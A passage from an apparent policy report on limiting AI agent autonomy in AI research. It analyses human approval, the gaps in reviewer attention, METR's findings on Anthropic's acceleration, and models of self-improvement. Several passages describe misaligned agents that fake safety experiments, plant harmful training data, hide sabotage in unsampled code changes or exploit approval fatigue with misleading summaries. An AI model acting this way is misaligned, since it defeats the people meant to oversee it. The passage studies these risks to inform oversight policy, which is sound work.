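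**Actions** vary too much for their number to be a useful limit. Opening a file and starting a training run each count as one action, and an agent can pack a hundred commands into a single script. The seven-hour Codex run would have used up a 200-action limit on tests alone. A limit of one action between approvals means that a person approves every command. Anthropic opposes laws that would require this, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agents that such laws would slow down, but its usage data support part of the argument, since even its experienced users move away from approving each step. Only about 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared irreversible, so most approvals would be for actions that someone could undo.

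A limit on **unreviewed changes** would interfere least with normal programming. An agent could work for seven hours or seventy, and the rule would apply only when its changes joined the shared code. Repairing the export button would need one review. The law would have to require review by a person, because Codex itself reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's code. It would have to count lines as well as changes, or a company could combine a month's work into one change. The limit could still miss research, because agents could run all 9,600 experiments on their own copies of the code and report a better training recipe in one sentence, without merging anything.

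The measure that best fits the worry about 200 agents is the number of agent-hours since a person last reviewed the work, added up across all the agents that person supervises. With a limit of 40 agent-hours, a programmer could leave one agent running from Friday evening until Sunday morning, while someone with 200 agents would have to review their work every 12 minutes. Yet the average OpenAI researcher, at 24.8 agent-hours a day, could comply with one review a day, and the company would still have thousands of agents at work, each within somebody's allowance. Adding up the hours across the whole company would catch this, but the rule would then limit how much AI a company may use, however closely people supervise it.

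## When human approval is meaningful

Rules that require human approval, and limits on how long agents may work between reviews, help only if the reviewer looks at the work. Suppose an agent at a frontier developer has written a new training script and wants to run it overnight on 1,000 chips. With a human in the loop, the cluster rejects the job until an engineer approves it. With a human on the loop, the job starts at once, and an engineer gets a message and can cancel it. With humans out of the loop, the job starts and nobody finds out unless they read the log.

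The engineer in the loop has the most power over the job, but the approval record looks the same whether they studied the script for an hour or clicked a button after eight seconds. Approval is meaningful when the person has the time, information, skill and authority to refuse. An engineer with 200 requests waiting lacks the time, and one who sees only the script's name lacks the information. An engineer who understands the script still lacks authority if a manager overrules every refusal that delays a run.

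### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which regulations often confuse. They define control as measures that act before or while a system operates, to prevent a failure. Oversight is review after the fact, or supervision at the level of policy and management. The engineer who must approve the overnight job exercises control, and a colleague who reads the log in the morning exercises oversight. The colleague can delete the resulting model and prevent a repeat, but the job has already run. To prevent a failure, an overseer needs a control, such as a cancel button.

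The same arrangement can count as either control or oversight. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human quality inspector. If the line and the inspector are one system, the inspector is a human in the loop, but if they are two systems, the inspector oversees the line from outside. A software company could describe its code reviewers either way, so a statute that required "control" without defining it would let companies relabel what they already do. A statute would be safer if it listed the actions that may not happen until a person has approved them.

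Manheim and Homewood don't accept a person's presence alone as evidence of supervision. In some systems people are there only to meet a requirement, and the system isn't designed to act on their judgment. Supervisors also get bored, lose skills they no longer practice and stop noticing alerts. A developer should therefore have to document which risk the supervision addresses, when the person steps in, what the arrangement depends on, how it could fail and when someone will review it.

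They are especially doubtful about code. In a complex system, they write, real-time oversight of code changes by language models "is not meaningful", because even its developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Tests and mathematical proofs can still check the code. Their claim about oversight goes too far for small changes, since an engineer can easily follow the whole repair to the export button. It is more convincing for a change that touches 40 files of training code, where more reading time might not help.

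### What the 2025 workshop asked of developers

Experts from universities, companies, nonprofits and policymaking attended the workshop behind Clymer and colleagues' paper and generally agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.

Two of the recommendations, on understanding how models are trained and on detecting misuse of computing power, belong to the earlier threshold (see "Rules that would make human involvement the limit"). The other threshold concerns agents that could bring AI to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Before agents reach this threshold, developers should promptly tell their home governments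 about any catastrophic risks they discover. They should also be able to protect their software from theft, including theft by their own AI systems. Clymer and colleagues call the routes to this threshold speculative and accept that AI may never cross it.

None of the four recommendations requires a person to approve anything. The explanation of what "understand" means comes closest to describing meaningful approval. Developers should fully understand how they build their models, beyond knowing the facts, and should not rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. An agent with its own goals could fake the results of a safety experiment or plant harmful material in the training data it generates. If an engineer approves the next training run after reading an agent's summary of its own tests, the approval is only as reliable as the agent.

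This addresses information and skill but not time or authority. It also doesn't specify who has to understand. In a company with thousands of employees, each part of the training process may have someone who understands it, while the person who approves the run understands only a few parts.

### How well people supervise machines

Governments relied on human supervision of software long before coding agents existed. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. This advice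 has had little effect in the United States, where Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, still describes a human in the loop as the default safeguard.

Two weaknesses come up repeatedly in research on supervision. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, and approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with answering one request after another. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people judge such requests by having 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

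Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven excessive ones. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, about eight seconds each. In another group, an AI model let harmless actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The model flagged all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

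These people had nothing real at stake, and an action nobody requested is not always a mistake, since some may have liked the idea of a lounge pass. The result is still discouraging for approval rules, because there were only 18 prompts and each described its action in plain language.

Programmers are more skilled but seem to have similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or opening a file of passwords, without a close look. The figure for less careful reviewers was 67%, but the difference could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also looked less closely at requests.

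Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The sample is not representative. The answers are also self-reported, but people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

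The request itself is part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves everything inside the script. The request to start the overnight training job has the same defect if it shows only a file name.

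Asking less often might then make people safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and argues that referring more requests to a person can make a system less safe. In Yan's experiment, fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions, but the session lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short for anyone to tire. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They also warn that a person who approves the same action repeatedly may be tired, so a tool should not be designed to treat those approvals as a sign that the person wants the action approved in future.

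Someone could also exploit this fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. An agent that writes its own approval requests would be in a good position to do both.

### An experiment with 280 research runs

The best evidence that approval can work in research comes from Zhu, Wang and Zhang's *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026). They had AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, run complete social science studies on four datasets, ranging from modern British health records to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In the unsupervised version, the agents did everything. In the structured version, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question,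 the method and the finished paper. Three experts, who did not know which version they were reading, looked for critical defects, such as questions that the data could not answer, invented references and conclusions that contradicted the results.

The experts found critical failures in 72% of the 100 unsupervised runs and 16% of the 100 structured ones. We cannot attribute the whole difference to people, because the structured version also had the fixed programs. Zhu and colleagues separated the two effects in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination.

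| | Person approves at three points | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs handle the data | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| AI model writes the data code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Removing the person raised the failure rate by 15 percentage points when the fixed programs were in place and by 25 when they were not. Human approval therefore accounts for 30% to 50% of the full 50-point gap, and the fixed programs account for the rest. With only 20 runs in each group, 15 points is a difference of three runs, which could be due to chance.

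The way the experiment counted failures also favors the human role. If the person found a flaw and refused to approve the paper, the run did not count as a failure. This is why only 16% of the structured runs counted as failures even though 35% lacked a credible method. A person who found fault with every paper would have had a perfect score under this rule, although it makes sense to score a checkpoint by what it stops.

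One of these refusals involved a study of whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation. The method assumed that rural and urban residents had followed similar trends before the scheme began, but a fixed statistical check showed that they had not. The AI reviewers at first played down the problem and suggested ways around it, but it became more prominent over several rounds of review, and the person finally refused to approve the paper. The check mattered as much as the refusal because it gave the person a result that no language model had produced.

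The person also approved the question and the method before seeing the final estimates. This may have helped, because an exciting result could not make a weak method look better. In AI research, this would mean approving an experiment's design before anyone knows whether it improves the model.

Zhu and colleagues looked at social science papers rather than training runs, and they did not record how long the person spent on each decision. But each study needed only three decisions, while a programmer may face hundreds of approval prompts in one session.

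### A working definition at LLVM

Some software projects have already had to decide what counts as human review. LLVM, an open-source project, makes tools for building compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. Its contributors may use any AI tool, but they must read and review all AI-generated code or text before asking anyone else to. They are fully accountable for the contribution and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy was still a draft in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, reported positive feedback from the project's council.

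The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, including one that responds to "@claude" on the code-hosting site GitHub. Automated reviewers may post only comments that a person has checked. The council separately approved the only exception, a bot that maintains certain build files.

The requirement to answer questions is the most useful part for a legislator. A log can record that somebody clicked "approve", but a person who did not read the code will have trouble explaining why a function now takes an extra argument. The test takes little effort because it needs only one knowledgeable colleague. Contributors could cheat by passing the questions to an AI model, which LLVM discourages, but that would be much harder in a live conversation.

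LLVM's situation differs from a frontier developer's. Its maintainers don't work for the contributor and lose nothing by refusing a change, while the engineers and reviewers at a company share a deadline. LLVM also wrote the rule mainly to protect its maintainers' time. Under its "golden rule", a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it, and new contributors should start with small changes they fully understand. LLVM can keep approval meaningful partly because it can turn away large amounts of code, which a company that profits from its agents' output does not want to do.

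The rule also leaves maintainers to judge whether a contribution is worth reviewing, by weighing factors that LLVM says are impossible to weigh objectively. A court would want a firmer standard. One participant in the discussion thread *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* found the rule too permissive, because the project had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple script, unless the community had approved them beforehand. On this view, one person should understand the change, and the people affected should also agree in advance that they want that kind of change.

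### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a reviewer can carefully read 300 lines of code an hour for six hours a day, or 1,800 lines a day. If a company's agents write 50,000 lines a day, the company needs about 28 full-time reviewers to read it all (50,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 27.8).

The number of reviewers depends on reading speed. At 150 lines an hour, which may be more realistic for difficult training code, the company needs 56 reviewers, and at 600 lines an hour it needs 14. The number also grows in proportion to the agents' output. If each of Anthropic's roughly 30,000 agents wrote just 100 lines a day, reading all of it would take about 1,700 people.

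A company with five reviewers instead of 28 could still approve everything. Each reviewer would have to get through 10,000 lines a day, at about two seconds per line. Every change would still have a recorded human approval. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents wrote.

The rubber-stamp objection to approval rules is that if agents produce work faster than people can judge it, a legal duty to approve everything leads either to a backlog or to people signing without judging the work, and most companies will prefer the signatures. The signature may even do harm, because it moves the blame to an employee who never had a chance to find the fault. Supporters of approval rules answer that people don't need to approve every line.

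People could approve an agent's plan instead of each line of its code. An agent can describe a 2,000-line change on one page, which a person can judge in a few minutes. Users seem to like this kind of review. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent asks for help, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. But 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and a plan doesn't reveal those. Agents also stray from plans. Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for. A rule based on plans would therefore need software that holds the agent to the plan, for example by blocking changes to any file the plan doesn't mention.

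Two reviewers can read 3,600 of the day's 50,000 lines. If the average change is 100 lines, they can sample 36 of the 500 changes, or about 7%. If an agent makes the same mistake in 50 changes, there is a 98% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If a misaligned agent hides one act of sabotage in one change, the chance is 7%, and the reviewer still has to recognize it. Sampling is a good way to measure the quality of routine work, but the other 464 changes go ahead without anyone's approval, so in Manheim and Homewood's terms sampling is oversight and not control.

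**Approval at set decisions.** A rule could require approval only for a short list of actions, such as starting a large training run (see "How autonomy levels are defined"). A company makes few such decisions, so the approver could spend days on each one. This rule comes closest to the structure that Zhu and colleagues tested. Developers already want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

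Approval requests at these points can also require more than a yes or no. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has a mode that returns an action to a person, who can change its settings or add information before it runs. If the person has to enter the size of a training run, they will at least have thought about it.

However, requiring approval only for the big decisions still leaves too much code to read. If agents write 50,000 lines a day for 60 working days before a training run, reading the three million lines of changes would take about 1,700 days. The approver will have to rely on a summary of changes to the data and training method, together with test results. The quality of the approval then depends on who wrote the summary and who ran the tests. The agents also need no approval between the listed decisions, which limits how much such a rule could slow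 research (see "Whether human approval would slow self-improvement").

### A test of meaningful approval

A workable test could draw on each of these sources. An approval would count as meaningful if all of the following were true:

1. The action could not begin until the person had decided.
2. The person can explain, without help from an AI system, what the action will do, why the company wants it and what could go wrong.
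3. Some of the evidence came from a source that the requesting agent could not influence, such as a fixed test program or a colleague's own experiment.
4. The person had enough time for the amount of material.
5. The person could refuse without being punished for it, and a refusal would stop the whole approach.

The last condition draws on Salerno and colleagues, who want tools to distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out an approach. Otherwise, when an engineer refuses a command, the agent can try to get the same result with a different one.

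The engineer's review of the export-button repair passes this test and takes only a few minutes. Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs passes if the approval covers the task as a whole, since the engineer could have explained what Claude was looking for and what it had access to. It fails if the law requires approval for each setting, because nobody judged the settings individually. Five reviewers who approve 50,000 lines a day fail the fourth condition, and would probably fail the second if anyone questioned them.

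A company could also test its approvers by mixing deliberately faulty requests in with the real ones and counting how many each person refuses, much as Yan mixed seven excessive actions into a day of 18. An inspector would learn more from the results than from a log of clicks, but would still need access to the records (see "Whether regulators could observe an autonomy limit"). The results would also give a realistic idea of how much protection approval offers. If an approver catches 60% of bad requests, as Yan's participants did, the chance that at least one of five independent bad requests gets through is about 92% (1 − 0.6⁵).

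The hardest case for the test is a training method that works for reasons nobody knows. Suppose agents spend 800 hours on experiments with small models and find an unusual change to the training recipe that makes the models markedly better. They ask to use it in the company's next large model. The approver has a week, complete authority and a fixed program that reruns the main experiment and confirms the gain in test scores. The approver can explain what the change does to the training code, but not why it helps or what else it might do to a model a thousand times larger.

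If that answer fails the second condition, the test is stricter than the standard human researchers apply to their own work, since they also adopt methods that work before anyone can explain them. If it passes, approval guarantees that a person knew what the company was about to do, but not that anyone could foresee the consequences. A legislator could accept the answer for small models and refuse it above a certain size, or require a trial at an intermediate size first. Either rule would catch a faked result and some side effects, but would miss any effect that nobody had thought to test for. This case will become more common as agents take over choosing hypotheses, because the people who approve the methods will less often be the people who thought of them.

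## Whether human approval would slow self-improvement

The approver in that last case has a week to judge a new training recipe. A group of 40 agents could finish the 800 hours of experiments behind it in 20 hours, so approval would take most of the project's time. A self-improvement loop that requires human approval at each step cannot accelerate beyond human control, which is one reason to believe that the danger lies in loops without people. The strength of this argument depends on how long approval takes.

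### The limit that human steps set on speed

Suppose that before coding agents existed, a research cycle, from the first idea to a better model, took 100 days. A rule now reserves 20 days of that work for people, who choose the experiments, read the results and approve the training run. Agents do the other 80 days of work ten times faster, in 8 days. The cycle now takes 28 days, so research goes about 3.6 times faster (100 ÷ 28).

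In general, if people must do a share *h* of the old cycle and the rest runs *k* times faster, the new cycle lasts *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* of the old one. The speed-up is the inverse:

speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors cannot speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. As *k* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/*h*.

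| Share of the old cycle that people must do | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | No limit on agents' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Every row has a person in the loop, yet the speed-up ranges from 1.8 to 100. The slowdown depends on how much human time the rule requires. A manager who spends half an hour per cycle signing off on everything would lower a tenfold speed-up to 9.9. An approver who takes five days to examine a short list of decisions would lower it to 6.9, and 20 days of careful reading would lower it to 3.6. A statute that required only "human approval" would permit all three.

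A legislator could also choose a maximum pace for research and calculate how much of the work people must do to keep to it. If agents are ten times faster than people, capping research at twice its old speed would require people to do the work that took up about 44% of the old cycle. With no limit on the agents' speed, the share is 50%. Such a rule would go far beyond requiring approval, since people would have to do about half the research themselves.

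Real projects can be faster or slower than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that people and agents take turns, but agents can start the next experiment while an engineer reads the last result, in which case the reading causes no delay. But faster agents also produce more to read. If agents write three times as much per cycle as people used to, and reviewers read all of it, the 20 days of review become 60 and the speed-up falls to about 1.5. The Decoder connects Amdahl's law with the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can shorten the wait by hiring more reviewers or by telling them to read less.

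### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's research has sped up while people remain involved in it. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

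Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those that a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all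 developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

The pace of AI progress can jump without automated research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR therefore looked for other causes. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

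Outsiders can weigh the argument from the index, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

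The exact size of Anthropic's speedup matters less for an autonomy cap than the conditions under which it happened. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could come soon. If the speedup was at least 1.3, the low estimate, Anthropic achieved it while people still took part in the main steps, and a ban on loops without people would have prevented little of it.

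### How Anthropic rated Claude's share

Anthropic reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as rated by the company's own models. That figure alone may not show how close Anthropic is to a self-improvement loop without people. The company published it with two other measures: how well people oversee agents' actions and how the company allocates its computing power.

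Anthropic used its own models to rate its models, which is a reason for suspicion, though the error could go either way. If the models saw human involvement where there was none, as Claude sometimes did in Anthropic's earlier usage study, the 26% would be too low. The rise from under 1% in February is harder to dismiss than the 26% itself. Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the economic commentator Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Six months of data from one company are weak evidence for that projection. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations to monitor such figures.

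The 26% of the work that Claude leads is too small a share to explain a doubling of the pace. Even if Claude did that work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the speed-up would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic counted shares of work rather than days in a cycle, and METR measured progress on benchmarks. Still, if METR is right about the doubling, much of it probably came from work that people direct closely, with Claude as a collaborator. In an example Brinsa gives from METR's interviews, researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI help they now try far more of them. This speeds up research even though the work is supervised by any definition.

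### Computing power as the other brake

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, models might improve only twice as fast, because researchers also need chips.

Cotra (2026), who did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how the two figures fit together. Progress depends on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Anthropic's example, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient instead of the usual three times, which is three normal years' progress (3³). Allowing for uncertainty,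 Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast as normal.

Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes both labor and computing power. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress grows with the square root of labor when the number of chips is fixed. Making algorithms improve two to three times faster then requires four to nine times as much labor. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Accounting for this, she estimates that about ten times as much labor is needed, with a wide margin of error. Other estimates differ a great deal. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimates that labor would have to speed up around five times to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that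 a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research considers far too high.

If Cotra's assumption is right, a cap slows research less than the formula alone implies. When AI makes researchers ten times faster, their algorithms improve about 3.2 times faster (√10). Reserving 5% of their old work for people cuts the labor speed-up to 6.9 times, a loss of 31%, but algorithms still improve 2.6 times faster, a loss of only 17%. With 20% reserved, algorithms improve 1.9 times faster, a loss of 40%. A human step can also cause no delay at all. During a 30-day training run, for example, an engineer can spend a week examining the plan for the next one.

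Scarce chips can also make human approval more valuable. Experiments compete for the chips, so whoever decides which experiments run has a lot of influence over the research. A rule requiring a person to make that decision would need few approvals and would cover most of the large experiments, though not the many small ones that run on a handful of chips.

Chips may also stop being the limit. Agents could find methods that need fewer large experiments, or a developer could buy so much hardware that it runs out of ideas to test before it runs out of chips. Human time would then be the main limit on the cycle, and the formula would apply in full. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck in computing power or data holding back Anthropic's progress. This does not contradict Cotra, since a shortage can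 reduce what each extra hour of labor yields without stopping the acceleration. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so a legislator cannot tell from the public report whether a cap would slow progress.

### When improvement sustains itself

A loop with people in it can be fast, and it could also be self-sustaining, in the sense that each gain produces a larger one. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences published a model of this in September 2026. The argument from I. J. Good depended on improvements not becoming harder to find too quickly, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses that condition as a ratio:

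*R* = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that potential that survives testing and integration and reaches the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if *R* is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use a similar number to tell whether an outbreak will spread.

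The model does not require AI to work alone. Burtsev treats the whole research organization as the system, including its people. *χ* can be high in a company where people are heavily involved, if they evaluate and integrate the AI's contributions efficiently. An agent that works by itself can have a low *χ* if its results fail testing or never reach the next model. On this account, the danger depends on *χ* rather than on whether people are in the loop.

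Human approval can still change the ratio. Suppose *a* is 1.5, *σ* is 1 and 90% of the potential gain gets through, so *R* is 1.35. If slow or overcautious approvers let only 60% through, *R* falls to 0.9 and the loop no longer sustains itself. Approvers who mostly refuse bad ideas would not have this effect, and might raise *χ* because fewer mistakes would reach the next model. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, human checkpoints cut the failure rate. If they did the same for AI research, the rule would make the loop stronger as well as safer.

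A rule that only delays research does not change *R*, but it limits how fast growth can be. At very high research speeds, the effect of a gain multiplies by *R* about once per cycle, so with *R* at 1.5 it doubles every 1.7 cycles. If a cycle takes six months from a discovery to a model that uses it, the effect doubles about every ten months. Adding a mandatory month of review to each cycle would stretch this to about a year. Running more agents could not make up for the lost month, because the limit comes from the length of the cycle.

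Burtsev distinguishes this kind of growth from faster research. More chips, money or staff speed up research without changing *R*, so the doubling at Anthropic could come from a loop that does not sustain itself. But a loop that has just passed the threshold looks much like ordinary acceleration, and outsiders would notice the difference only later. The growth can also stop on its own, because *σ* rises as researchers exhaust an approach, until a new idea creates room for more progress.

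In this model, rules that apply to one company at a time may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and improvements that pass between them, through published papers or departing staff, add 0.4 in each direction. Neither laboratory's self-improvement would sustain itself alone, but the pair's combined *R* is 1.1, so together they would be over the threshold even if each company's approvers did their job. Anthropic's redactions, whatever the public loses by them, presumably reduce this transfer.

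Burtsev presents the numerical scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. To apply the model, somebody would have to estimate *a*, *χ* and *σ* over several generations of AI models, from data that only the developers have.

### Regulating the speed or the missing person

Some people conclude that laws should regulate AI-accelerated research even when humans supervise it. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the danger. Cotra reasons that gains in speed compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On this view, a law that applied only once humans were no longer involved would take effect after most of the acceleration had happened.

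Shorter cycles leave outsiders less time to examine each model. At 100 days per cycle, an agency that needs six months to examine a model falls about two cycles behind. At 28 days, it falls more than six behind, even though people inside the company still spend 20 days on each cycle. The approvers also have a harder job, because those 20 days now fill most of each cycle instead of a fifth of it.

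The opposing view is that people in the loop can still notice and refuse even when progress is fast. One engineer can stop a training run that agents prepared in a night as easily as one a team prepared in a year. OpenAI relies on this kind of control when it reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Without a cap, a company could automate those decisions too, leaving no one responsible for refusing. This is a good reason to require human approval even if it doesn't slow self-improvement.

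The weaker half of the claim is that people would notice the acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration due to AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. So people inside the company had noticed that research was speeding up, though they disagreed about the cause, and the public got the more reassuring version. A rule requiring human approval gives power to people inside the company but doesn't inform anyone outside it.

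Legislators could act on both views. Requiring human approval for listed decisions protects the power to refuse, while a minimum interval between large training runs, or a limit on the computing power available for research, would restrict speed directly. A legislator who adopted only the approval requirement should not expect it to restrict speed the way those limits would.

AI researchers disagree about drawing such lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from frontier developers, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected gradual progress from tools that speed up programming, to agents that handle parts of a project under human direction, to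 systems that run whole research cycles. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than employees of the leading companies. One professor expected that at the last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people by any means.

The sample of 25 is small and probably leans toward people who already took the subject seriously, since Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found ten of the participants through referrals and personal contacts. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR measured, so some participants may have changed their minds.

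Participants in Field and colleagues' study were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favored measures to make companies more transparent. The study defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. This is looser than a ban, so support for a ban may be lower still. The most common worries were that a few organizations would gain too much power and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Both worries could apply even to a company where a conscientious person approves every step.

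## Commercial pressure toward more autonomy

Having a person approve every step costs money, and companies that sell coding agents and companies that buy them both want to spend less on it. They would therefore resist a cap on autonomy, and would resist it more strongly as agents improved.

### From suggested lines to overnight work

GitHub Copilot, the first mass-market AI programming assistant, was released as a preview in June 2021. It suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion. Claude Code, released in February 2025, edited files and ran commands, but asked the user for permission before each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users avoided these prompts in two ways. Some ran the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do but takes work to set up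 for each new tool. Others turned off all the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option.

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a middle option for Claude Code called auto mode, in which a classifier (an AI program that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action and blocks the risky ones. AI News Hub's *Claude Code Gets Auto Mode With AI-Based Permission Controls* (2026) dates the first release to March 24. Anthropic's launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explained that under the old default users could not "kick off a large task and walk away".

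Five months later, on August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October the company said most of its other Claude apps would follow. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude goes back to asking for approval.

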